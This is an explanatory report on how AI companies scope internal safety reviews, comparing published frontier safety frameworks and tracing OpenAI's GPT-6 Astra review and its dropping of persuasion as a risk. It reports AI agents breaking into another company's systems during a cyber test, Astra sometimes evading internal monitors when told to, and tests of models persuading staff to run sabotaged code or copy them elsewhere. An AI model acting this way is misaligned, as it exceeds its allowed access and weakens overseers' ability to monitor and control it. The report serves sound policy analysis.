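# What AI companies' internal safety reviews cover, and who decides

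## What a safety review is and how its list of risks is drawn up

An internal safety review is the process by which an AI company decides whether one of its models or products is safe enough to train further, use in-house or release. Staff test the model for particular dangers, add safeguards where the results call for them, and give the evidence to whoever can approve the next step. The big developers have published their rules for the most severe dangers in documents known as frontier safety frameworks. OpenAI calls its document the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. The first appeared in September 2023. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared these documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and counted twelve companies that had one by December 2025.

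A framework commits a company to look for certain kinds of harm, such as help with cyberattacks, which are called risk categories. A review's scope consists of these categories and the models, products and stages of development that the review covers. The company usually sets this scope itself.

### One model's review

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful example because OpenAI published something about almost every step. OpenAI first set the risk categories. Its Preparedness Framework has three "tracked" categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them while it is still in development. The Safety Advisory Group, a staff body, approves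 the analysis of possible harms behind each category.

During training, OpenAI relies mainly on containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes isolated machines with no live internet access, and a safety review each time a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release. Much of this is new. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and kept certain larger runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

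The documentation for this step is still being developed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The ideal is a "safety case", a full, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration.

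Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, often before public release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards for one such deployment; a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations for Astra, which tested whether the model behaved as intended and respected its limits, and could delay internal use. OpenAI then restricted access for a period before staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent. A monitoring system tracked Astra's tool use and could page a person with the power to stop the model.

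The pre-release tests fall into two groups. One checks the model against OpenAI's ordinary product policies, on self-harm, violence, fraud, sexual content and, for users under 18, such things as eating disorders and emotional reliance. For these the card compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other group covers the tracked categories, and there the scores feed a formal classification:

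- In biology, one of the tests has 322 virology troubleshooting questions. OpenAI took 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores, as its indicative threshold, and Astra scored about 56%. After an adjustment for questions the model refused to answer, it passed the mark on three such tests out of four, and OpenAI treated it as High.
- In cybersecurity, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a hardened browser and a goal, and offered no ideas of their own. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some defences, and 12 hours later it had one on the official release. With this and other results, OpenAI judged the model Critical.
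- In self-improvement, Astra scored 78% on a test built from 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments. That was below the mark for High.

Outside testers also took part, among them the security firm Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body.

OpenAI compiled an internal Safeguards Report, which the Safety Advisory Group used in making its recommendation. The company's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. OpenAI publishes a summary of the report in the system card and withholds the rest, partly because it could help attackers. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board sits above the leadership. In its November account, OpenAI says its determinations "may be" reviewed with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, so it is unclear how many are.

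OpenAI released Astra with its most advanced cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers. Software continues to monitor the model's reasoning and actions, and can pause or stop a task that looks unauthorised. OpenAI later corrected the card's scores on a health benchmark, on 22 September, because it had run the benchmark with the wrong settings.

### Who draws the line

OpenAI chose its three categories and set its own thresholds, as the main international agreement allows. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and METR counts four more since. The signatories promised to publish a framework for severe risks and to assess risk "across the AI lifecycle". They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be "intolerable" without adequate mitigation and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could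 not keep its risks within those thresholds. The text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains no list of risks. Each company decides which risks count as severe, with input from "trusted actors" that include its home government "as appropriate".

The commitments are voluntary. They include a duty to explain how the company set its thresholds, which would let outsiders challenge the reasoning, but the text sets no penalty for companies that fail to do this. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, a November 2025 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, found that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds.

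At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to go further and develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Two and a half years later, shared thresholds were still a proposal, at least among the companies. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for industry-wide limits tied to how well developers can monitor their models, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its own pause in training that September. This is a weakness of thresholds that each company sets alone, because the company with the strictest threshold is put at a disadvantage and its rivals need not follow.

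### How a risk gets onto the short list

Most frameworks keep a short list of extreme risks apart from the company's wider product policies, as OpenAI does with Astra's two groups of tests. The fullest common account of how developers choose that list is the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the document is partly a description of their practice and partly a defence of it. It gives four features that make a risk suitable for a framework:

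1. Added risk over existing tools. The model has to make things worse than, say, a search engine already does.
2. Severity and scale. The Forum has in mind severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, though it concedes that developers share no standard figure.
3. Credibility. There must be a plausible path from the model to the extreme harm. An unlikely path can still qualify.
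4. Speed or irreversibility. The harm could arrive at once, or nobody could undo it, and there would be little warning.

The Forum writes of risks that "share" these features, so the natural reading is that a risk needs all four.

The Forum sees consensus emerging on three areas. The first is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, where a model might give a small group abilities that only a few well-resourced actors have had. The second is advanced cyberattacks, especially on critical infrastructure. The third is advanced autonomous behaviour, meaning either a model that pursues goals in conflict with people's intentions or AI systems that improve themselves faster than anyone can govern them. Every member's framework covered at least two of the three. The Forum admits that the autonomy risks have no historical precedent and no established method of assessment. Their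 inclusion suggests that the credibility test depends a good deal on which experts a company finds persuasive.

Developers use threat modelling, a method from cybersecurity and national security, to turn a broad worry into a testable risk. Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how a model could help bring it about. Or they can start from something a model can do and ask what harm it might lead to. The Forum recommends both. Analysts then use forecasts, expert surveys, workshops and tabletop exercises to narrow the scenario to a type of attacker, the tasks that attacker must complete and the help a model could give.

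Astra's biology tests follow from OpenAI's threat model for the High threshold, which concerns a novice trying to produce a known biological threat. OpenAI's staff hypothesised that the novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting that isn't written down. The four tests for that threshold therefore measure knowledge of laboratory work and troubleshooting. If the hypothesis is wrong, the tests measure the wrong thing, however carefully OpenAI runs them.

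### What the short list leaves out

Strictly applied, the four tests exclude much of what people worry about. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, lists invasions of privacy, effects on jobs and the amplification of bias alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Job losses could be enormous, but they would probably build up visibly over years, so they fail the test of speed. Bias and privacy violations are already common without the newest model, so the risk it adds may look small. A model that habitually flatters users might do a little harm in each of many millions of conversations without ever causing a single catastrophic event. These harms can still be important, and the Forum does not claim otherwise. It says they belong under the wider policies.

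The first test also depends on a choice of baseline. OpenAI's framework defines its High threshold for biology by comparing a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. At the time of the Forum's survey of its members, Meta asked whether a model made possible outcomes that existing tools could not, and it counted other companies' frontier models among those tools. With a moving baseline like Meta's, one developer's careless release lowers the measured risk of every developer's next model. The Forum calls the cumulative version of this "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk and the total keeps rising, though no single model crosses a threshold. A fixed baseline avoids that, but the Forum objects that it could handicap a careful developer while others continue with weaker safeguards.

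There is still a decent case for keeping the list narrow. A framework can oblige a company to stop training or withhold a product, and companies are unlikely to accept that remedy for every complaint about a chatbot. Nuclear energy and finance also separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions. The Forum argues that governments broadly agree nobody should help build a nerve agent, whereas cultures differ over many other AI harms. Karnofsky notes that American nuclear regulators assess only accidents that could damage the reactor core, while the possible harms of AI are broader and vaguer. He thinks companies should publish rough commitments early and revise them often, and that they should be judged partly on how often they revise them.

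The argument holds only if the wider policies cover the risks left off the short list and can stop a launch when necessary. The Forum's report does not examine whether they do. It also gives developers less authority to decide what risk is acceptable than the Forum's members exercise in practice. It concludes that developers can be open about their thresholds, but that the final decision on acceptable risk requires public discussion and "appropriate governance structures".

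### Gaps in scope and accepted risks

When a harm gets past a review, the point where it got past matters a great deal. Four kinds of gap recur in the cases below.

In the simplest kind of gap, the company's framework omits the risk, so no one has the job of looking for it. In the second kind, the framework includes the risk but sets no test or no threshold for it. Magic, a developer of coding models, named four threats in its policy and gave illustrative danger levels, but left the detailed tests for later.

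The third kind of gap is a test that cannot block a launch. Staff run it, but no rule requires anyone to act on a bad result. The alignment evaluations for Astra, by contrast, were launch-blocking, meaning they could stop its release for internal use.

Last, a product or a stage of development may never enter review. The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR compared applied to a new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards did not cover. An update that changes how a model treats people without making it more capable could fall outside that rule, however many people use the model. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

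A risk is accepted, by contrast, when the company looks for it, finds something, and goes ahead anyway. On the day of Astra's release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that the model's monitorability had fallen, meaning that its written reasoning was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released the model, pointing out that the evidence came largely from tests that instructed it to evade, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions in OpenAI's alignment evaluations. A critic may think that decision wrong, but the critic and the company are arguing over the same findings, so adding another risk to the list would not help. The remedy, if there is one, is a different judgement or a different decision-maker.

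The boundary is not always clear. The UK's AI Security Institute also examined Astra's monitorability, but it had limited time and could not finish testing the model as an agent. OpenAI accepted that risk even though this part of the evidence was incomplete.

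## What twelve published safety frameworks cover and omit

Omitted risks are the easiest gap to spot from outside, because the frameworks are public. SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on risk management, has compared them in detail. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025 against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, which sells models to businesses, scored lowest with 8%.

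These figures measure the frameworks against a benchmark that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. Its criteria come from a risk-management scheme by Siméon Campos, SaferAI's chief executive, and several co-authors, who adapted practices from nuclear power, aviation and finance. Stelling and colleagues point out that those industries have had decades to develop. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach only 54%, but that is still three times the median, so most of the twelve could improve a lot by copying each other.

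### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

For each criterion, the assessors gave each company one of seven scores between 0% and 100%. A framework gets 0% if it ignores the criterion and 50% if it addresses it moderately, and firm commitments score higher than statements about what a company "may" do. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency. The assessors published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can challenge them in detail.

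The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Only part of the first dimension measures scope directly:

- Coverage of known risks (5% of the total score). The assessors look for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and loss of control, including the automation of AI research. They also want the company to break loss of control down into more specific dangers, such as a model that copies itself or deceives its developers.
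- Justified exclusions (5%). If a company leaves one of these risks out, it should give a strong reason, backed by the scientific literature, its own disclosed threat modelling or named outside experts. A company can also satisfy this criterion by leaving nothing out.
- Search for unknown risks (5%). The company should commit to looking, before release, for kinds of danger that are not yet on its list. Work by its own staff counts for 70% of this score and work by outsiders for 30%.

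Only 15% of the total depends on how wide the list is, how the company defends it and whether anyone is looking for additions. The overall ranking is a poor guide to scope because it mostly reflects other things, such as information security, monitoring and whether the company has a risk officer.

### Which risks each company lists

METR's survey is more useful here because it lists the threats that each framework covers. The table below shows the frameworks as they stood in December 2025. It sorts METR's entries into six categories and adds some detail from Stelling and colleagues and from the Future of Life Institute's risk identification indicator, which examined five of the twelve companies.

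| Company | Biological and chemical | Nuclear and radiological | Cyber | Loss of control | AI research automation | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2, May 2025) | Yes | Yes | Under evaluation | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Yes | Research category | Yes | Research categories | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0, September 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Exploratory | Yes | Yes |
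| Meta (version 1.1, July 2025) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| xAI (August 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as "advanced autonomy" | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Magic | Biological only | No | Yes | Self-replication | Yes | No |
| G42 | Biological only | No | Yes | No | No | No |
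| Naver | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cohere | No | No | Malware and insecure code | No | No | No |

Anthropic's row covers an earlier version of its policy, which the company replaced with version 3.0 in February 2026. OpenAI still had the same three tracked categories when it reviewed GPT-6 Astra that September.

Eleven of the twelve frameworks list some form of biological danger, and eleven list some form of cyber danger. Only six list the automation of AI research, and only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's list manipulation. METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of NVIDIA, Naver and Cohere, so Google DeepMind is the only company with a threshold for manipulation. European regulators, however, include manipulation among the four risks that every signatory of their code must assess.

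Cohere and NVIDIA also list more everyday harms. Both include illegal discrimination, and Cohere adds child sexual exploitation. These are closer to the harms that most developers leave to their wider product policies, and listing them doesn't raise a company's score under SaferAI's coverage criterion. A company could get full marks for coverage even if its framework omitted privacy, children's safety and emotional dependence on chatbots.

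The twelve are also a favourable sample, since they are the companies that published a framework. Stelling and colleagues name six others, including the French developer Mistral AI, that promised a framework at the Seoul summit but had not produced one. The Future of Life Institute found no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

### Risks on the list with no threshold attached

A "yes" in the table does not always mean that a framework sets a formal threshold for that risk. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set formal thresholds for CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research. The lower weapons threshold covered a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, and the higher one covered a model that could substantially help a state programme. Anthropic described cyber operations as a category under ongoing evaluation and set no formal threshold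 for them, so a worrying result would not have triggered the same required safeguards.

OpenAI's research categories are a similar case. They include nuclear and radiological risks and several forms of loss of control: long-range autonomy, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and "sandbagging", when a model deliberately does badly on a test. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 75% for coverage of known risks, the joint highest score, partly because it had divided the problem so finely. In their results section, they mistakenly call the research categories "tracked subcategories", though their summary of OpenAI uses the correct term. The mistake is important because a research category carries no thresholds or required safeguards.

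Google DeepMind's is the other framework that scored 75%. It covers all the main categories that SaferAI looks for and has two levels for a model whose reasoning might let it escape human control. But it describes these levels as exploratory and illustrative, so it sets no rule for how much risk the company would accept.

A company can reasonably list a risk before anyone knows how to set a threshold for it. Listing the risk gives staff a reason to study it, and a bad threshold could be worse than none if people relied on it. But an outsider can't easily tell whether the company is working towards a threshold or has put the matter aside. Safeguards against loss of control scored lowest in the treatment dimension, with a median of 6%, and the companies mostly described research directions instead of measures they would take.

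### Meta's list and Meta's score

Meta's framework, first published in February 2025, is a good test of the scoring because its list is narrow and its method is unusually clear. It begins with six outcomes that Meta wants to prevent. Three are cyber outcomes: a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company, the automated discovery and exploitation of critical software flaws before defenders can patch them, and widespread economic damage through scams. The other three concern chemical and biological weapons, and range from people with little skill obtaining known weapons to experts making new biological ones.

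For each outcome, Meta works backwards to find the steps that could lead to it. It then writes threat scenarios, each describing an essential part of the route, and tests whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of them. Meta reasons that if the model can't get someone past that essential part, it can't bring about the outcome. If the model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta finds no way to mitigate the risk, the model is at the critical level and Meta stops developing it. A model that gives significant help with a scenario without enabling it is one level lower, and Meta does not release it.

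Few companies commit so plainly to stopping, so the rule is strict in that respect. But the test covers only the paths to harm that Meta has identified, and those harms are all cyber, chemical or biological.

SaferAI gave Meta 25% for coverage of known risks. The assessors' reasons were that Meta leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, persuasion, loss of control and the automation of AI research, and that it cites no literature or taxonomy behind its choice. For justified exclusions they gave it 10%. The two criteria have equal weight, so the score for the group is:

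(0.5 × 25%) + (0.5 × 10%) = 17.5%, which SaferAI rounds to 18%.

That group makes up 40% of the risk identification dimension. The search for unknown risks makes up 20%, and there Meta scored zero. The remaining 40% is risk modelling, the work of tracing how a danger could turn into harm, and Meta's 41% was the best of all twelve companies. The dimension therefore comes to:

(0.4 × 17.5%) + (0.2 × 0%) + (0.4 × 41%) = about 23%.

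Meta's overall score of 21% is the average of this score and its scores for analysis (27%), treatment (20%) and governance (15%). If Meta added every missing category and broke loss of control down as SaferAI asks, it could get full marks on both coverage and exclusions. Its overall score would then rise by about eight points to just under 30%, putting it in third place without any change to its security, governance or ability to find new dangers.

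### The reasons companies give for leaving risks out

Meta's 10% score for exclusions is harsher than it may first appear, because Meta publishes a rule for which risks it covers. A risk must be plausible, catastrophic, "net new" and either instantaneous or irremediable. These four tests closely resemble the Frontier Model Forum's. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the tests imply a reason for each exclusion, but Meta doesn't say which test excludes loss of control, persuasion or nuclear weapons.

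Without that step, the rule explains very little. OpenAI uses almost the same tests as Meta, adding that a risk must be measurable, yet it tracks AI self-improvement and Meta does not. Either the two companies disagree about the facts or they apply the words differently, and outsiders can't tell which. OpenAI scored highest on this criterion, at 50%, although it also omits the final step.

The full set of scores shows how rare an explanation is:

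| Company | Known risks covered | Exclusions justified | Search for unknown risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% | 7% |
| Meta | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 10% | 7% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% |
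| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% |

The Future of Life Institute found that companies' approaches to choosing which risks to cover are similarly uneven. Anthropic says it draws on commissioned reports, conversations with domain experts and input from forecasters. OpenAI describes a structured process that uses its own research and, where appropriate, consults academics and the US government. Google DeepMind cites "early research" without describing a method, and xAI sets out no formal process.

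When companies do explain an omission, they usually say the science is immature. Cohere leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating models because it considers the studies of these risks limited in method and often unclear about how the harm would happen. Anthropic gave much the same reason for omitting persuasion from version 2.2 of its framework.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer dispute this reasoning in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The paper appeared in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, though the views are their own. They expect superintelligent AI built with present knowledge to end in disaster, but their point about exclusions doesn't depend on that forecast. They argue that a company could justify leaving out persuasion by estimating that the risk of catastrophe from it is below some small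 figure, but not by saying it doesn't understand persuasion, because a poorly understood risk may be large. They add that Anthropic had also committed to showing that no threat it was not evaluating posed a substantial risk, and they regard persuasion as an obvious counter-example.

I think the logic is right, but it leaves companies with a practical problem, because a threshold has to rest on some measurement. OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable excludes poorly understood risks almost by design. A company could list such a risk openly, state what evidence would allow it to set a threshold, and return to the question on a fixed date. SaferAI gives extra credit to companies that do part of this by saying which risks they might monitor in future and what criteria those risks would have to meet.

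### Looking for risks that nobody has listed

Any list drawn up in advance will miss some risks. Collman and colleagues compare this to walking through a minefield, where avoiding the mines you can detect isn't enough. They say petroleum companies separate "known" risks, which someone has documented and mitigated or signed off on, from "unknown" risks, which the company did not expect. When something goes wrong or nearly does, investigators try to move risks from the unknown group to the known one.

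SaferAI looks for a comparable process before a model's release, mainly open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for new kinds of harm instead of checking for harms already on a list. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a model that can suddenly take in much longer texts and so learn a new task from material the user supplies. That might change the model's dangers even if no one had thought of a new category of harm. Nine companies scored zero on this measure. Amazon got 10% for saying that its network of expert testers helps reveal emerging capabilities, and G42 and NVIDIA got 7%.

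In the first version of its framework, from December 2023, OpenAI described its list of risk categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and provided for a dedicated workstream to find and add new ones. It dropped the workstream from the April 2025 version.

The zeros for unknown risks are probably too low in a couple of cases. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with promising to keep assessing whether other domains pose severe risks. It also credits Meta with holding workshops to identify new catastrophic outcomes and designing tests for any it finds. Stelling and colleagues quote Meta's commitment to run an exercise in advance, when it expects a model to go well beyond the current frontier, to determine whether the model "may pose novel risks". They use that passage to score Meta's risk modelling but record that they found no relevant quotation for unknown risks, and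 it's hard to see why the passage earns no credit there.

Meta scored 63%, the best of the twelve, for discovering new risks after release and feeding them back into its assessments. The researchers who scored the frameworks note a weakness in what triggers a new exercise. Meta commits to one when a model can carry out a threat scenario from end to end. A model that caused an unfamiliar kind of harm well short of that might not trigger one, and Meta doesn't say how often it runs its periodic exercises.

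Bug bounties and ordinary red teaming, which the Future of Life Institute mentions for both Anthropic and OpenAI, are only a partial substitute. They are good at finding new ways to break a safeguard. They can also reveal that the company has been guarding against the wrong thing, but only if testers are free to report that.

Collman and colleagues want companies to go further and estimate the total risk, including the risk from dangers they haven't thought of. They accept that the figure would be a guess and that critics would dispute it, and they see that as an advantage. It could expose a company that is relying on an implausibly low number. But there is little evidence from which to estimate the probability of an unimagined danger, and a guess could look more reliable than it is. A duty to search for such dangers and record the findings seems easier to check.

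### Changes to the lists

A framework can gain a category and become weaker in other ways. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in version 3.0, in September 2025. The previous version had defined its threshold for AI research partly by the example of doubling the 2020–2024 pace of progress. The new version refers to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Its definitions for weapons and cyberattacks also became less precise, according to Stelling and colleagues. The new version also lets the company weigh a model's risk against the risk competitors' models already add.

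Several revisions to Anthropic's policy changed what the company had to do about the listed risks without removing any risk from the list, so a table of risk categories doesn't show them. After the first version, Anthropic removed a commitment to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. In May 2025, a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the set of insiders against whom it had to protect that model from theft. Version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic published extensive reasoning for version 3.0, and Stelling and colleagues treat that as a model for other companies, which often revise their frameworks without explanation.

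xAI's change was more awkward. Its draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, and the final version in August did not, though METR still counts the numerical measures that remained as thresholds. In between, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests were above the levels in the draft.

### How much weight the scores can bear

These scores cover only published text, and a company's practice can be better or worse. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to share its evaluation results. Anthropic got no credit for the open-ended red teaming it described in 2022, because its framework didn't promise to continue it. Companies also have a reason to write down less than they actually do, since a detailed commitment can create legal liability. And a company whose models are far from dangerous can easily promise a great deal. On 16 of the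 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as the leading developers.

SaferAI chose the criteria and the weights, and it also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. This is a conflict of interest, though SaferAI discloses it and publishes its reasoning, which readers can check for favouritism. The assessors also make some errors. They mark Amazon down for omitting nuclear and radiological risks, although Amazon has a threshold for CBRN weapons. They praise Google DeepMind for naming the councils that take part in its decisions, but report elsewhere that version 3.0 removed the names. Errors like these would change an overall score by a point or two at most, but they matter more to anyone judging a company's scope by a single criterion, such as coverage.

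Meta and Google DeepMind are especially hard to compare. SaferAI puts Meta a point ahead, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score in SaferAI's first round, in October 2024, and that Meta had overtaken it by July 2025. Meta had published its first framework in the meantime, but SaferAI had also stopped counting system cards and research papers and now counted only frameworks. Some of Meta's rise may therefore come from this change in method.

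Google DeepMind made a related complaint about the July 2025 ratings, telling *TIME* that they did not take into account all of its safety efforts. The complaint is partly fair, because SaferAI gives no credit for work described only in Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), which covers red teaming, safety tuning, filters, privacy controls and technology for tracing where content came from. Stelling and colleagues chose this approach deliberately because they wanted to measure what a company has committed to keep doing, and a progress report mostly records what it has already done.

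## Persuasion: removed by OpenAI and added by Google DeepMind in 2025

In December 2025, Google DeepMind was the only one of the twelve companies with a threshold for manipulation. OpenAI had set thresholds for persuasion, a closely related risk, in 2023 but dropped them in April 2025, five months before Google DeepMind added its manipulation threshold. The two companies were considering similar technology and had access to much the same research, so the rules each uses to choose risks probably explain much of the difference between their decisions.

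### Persuasion in OpenAI's first framework

In its statement for the UK AI Safety Summit of November 2023, OpenAI named persuasion as a risk it meant to track. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published that December, made persuasion one of four tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. Model autonomy covered models that replicate themselves or carry out AI research.

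Each category had four levels. OpenAI defined the levels for persuasion by the kind of human persuasion a model could match, because a model could then produce such material at almost no cost:

- Low: a low-quality article.
- Medium: typical human work, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly chosen person.
- High: a "country-wide change agent", able to affect elections dramatically.
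- Critical: content strong enough to make almost anyone act against their natural interest.

OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was Medium or lower once safeguards were in place. In one of the document's two worked examples, a newly trained model reaches High risk for persuasion. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group accepts the finding, the company's leadership agrees, and OpenAI holds back the model until safeguards bring the risk down to Medium. OpenAI also tightens security, probably against foreign disinformation groups that might try to steal the model.

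OpenAI also sketched some tests, with placeholders for the results. One would compare how much a model and a person, each acting as a digital "friend" in long-term conversations, changed people's political beliefs. Others would measure donations to charity, or check whether a model could persuade OpenAI's own employees to run sabotaged code or copy the model to a new location. A model that could persuade employees to do either might escape its developer's control, a risk separate from political influence.

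### The categories and criteria of April 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) added research categories alongside the tracked categories, which OpenAI measures before every release the framework covers. Research categories are capabilities that don't meet the criteria for tracking but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI commits to work on threat models and tests for them, and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews of this work and can recommend changes.

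| Risk | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, under CBRN | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, under CBRN | Research |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked, under model autonomy | Tracked |
| Self-replication and long-range autonomy | Tracked, under model autonomy | Research |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Neither |

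In 2023, OpenAI's persuasion category included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). In 2025, OpenAI moved deception to a research category on undermining safeguards and social engineering to one on long-range autonomy. It dropped the persuasion category's central concern, a model's power to change what large numbers of people believe.

To become a tracked category, a capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's. OpenAI did not publish an assessment of persuasion against each of them. OpenAI wrote that the framework concerns risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Severity is therefore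 the only criterion that OpenAI's explanation points to, and the rest have to be worked out from the definitions:

1. Plausible. There must be an identifiable causal path from the model to severe harm. Persuasion probably passes. In 2023 OpenAI itself described a Critical persuader as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets. A campaign that turned people against a vaccine during a lethal epidemic would be another path, though it would run through the choices of a great many people.
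2. Measurable. There must be tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. This one is doubtful. Researchers can measure how far a conversation moves someone's opinion, but that is a long way from the chance of a catastrophe.
3. Severe. A plausible threat model must end in harm on the scale of OpenAI's definition. On OpenAI's reasoning, this is where persuasion fails. A manipulated election could do a country great damage without killing thousands of people, and nobody could easily put a price on it.
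4. Net new. The outcome must be one that nobody could bring about with the tools of 2021, at the same scale, with the same type of actor or at the same cost. Propaganda is old, but in 2021 no one could cheaply hold a separate, well-argued conversation with each of a million people. Because the definition counts cost and scale, persuasion has a good claim to pass.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable. People must feel the harm at once, or there must be no feasible way to put it right. Persuasion looks weak here. Opinions usually take time to spread, and opponents can argue back. An election result is harder to reverse, but most democracies hold another election within a few years.

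Persuasion probably fails at least two of the five criteria, and a company that applied them strictly could reasonably decline to track it. It's less clear why severity became decisive in 2025, since persuasion had been on the 2023 list under almost the same threshold. The 2023 framework covered "catastrophic" risk, which it also defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or the severe harm or death of "many individuals".

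The five criteria also don't explain why persuasion isn't a research category, since research categories are by definition risks that don't meet them. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to the research list because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, and it gave a paragraph of reasons. If OpenAI thought persuasion was merely hard to measure, the research list was the obvious place for it. Leaving it off both lists implies a stronger judgement, that persuasion has little potential even to contribute to severe harm, which OpenAI didn't argue for.

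OpenAI argued that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions at the level of society. That is also true of biological weapons, yet OpenAI still tracks biology. Its guidelines for a model at the Critical level in biology include contributing to better public policy and pandemic preparedness.

### Who can change the list

Under the 2023 rules, any team at OpenAI could propose a change to the framework by submitting the new wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it. The Safety Advisory Group assessed the case, and its chair passed it to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designated. Leadership made the decision, and the board could reverse it.

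The 2025 version keeps most of this procedure. The advisory group reviews proposed changes, leadership decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. The new text does not specify who may propose a change or what evidence a proposal must contain. Leadership appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and can act without the group's participation. The 2023 version called for leadership to consult the board on those appointments, but the 2025 version does not. The same executives therefore decide both which risks can delay a model's release and whether to release it.

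If OpenAI followed its own procedure in early 2025, someone wrote a case for removing persuasion from its framework, including the evidence against removing it. Neither the new framework nor OpenAI's announcement contains such a case.

### Where OpenAI moved the risk

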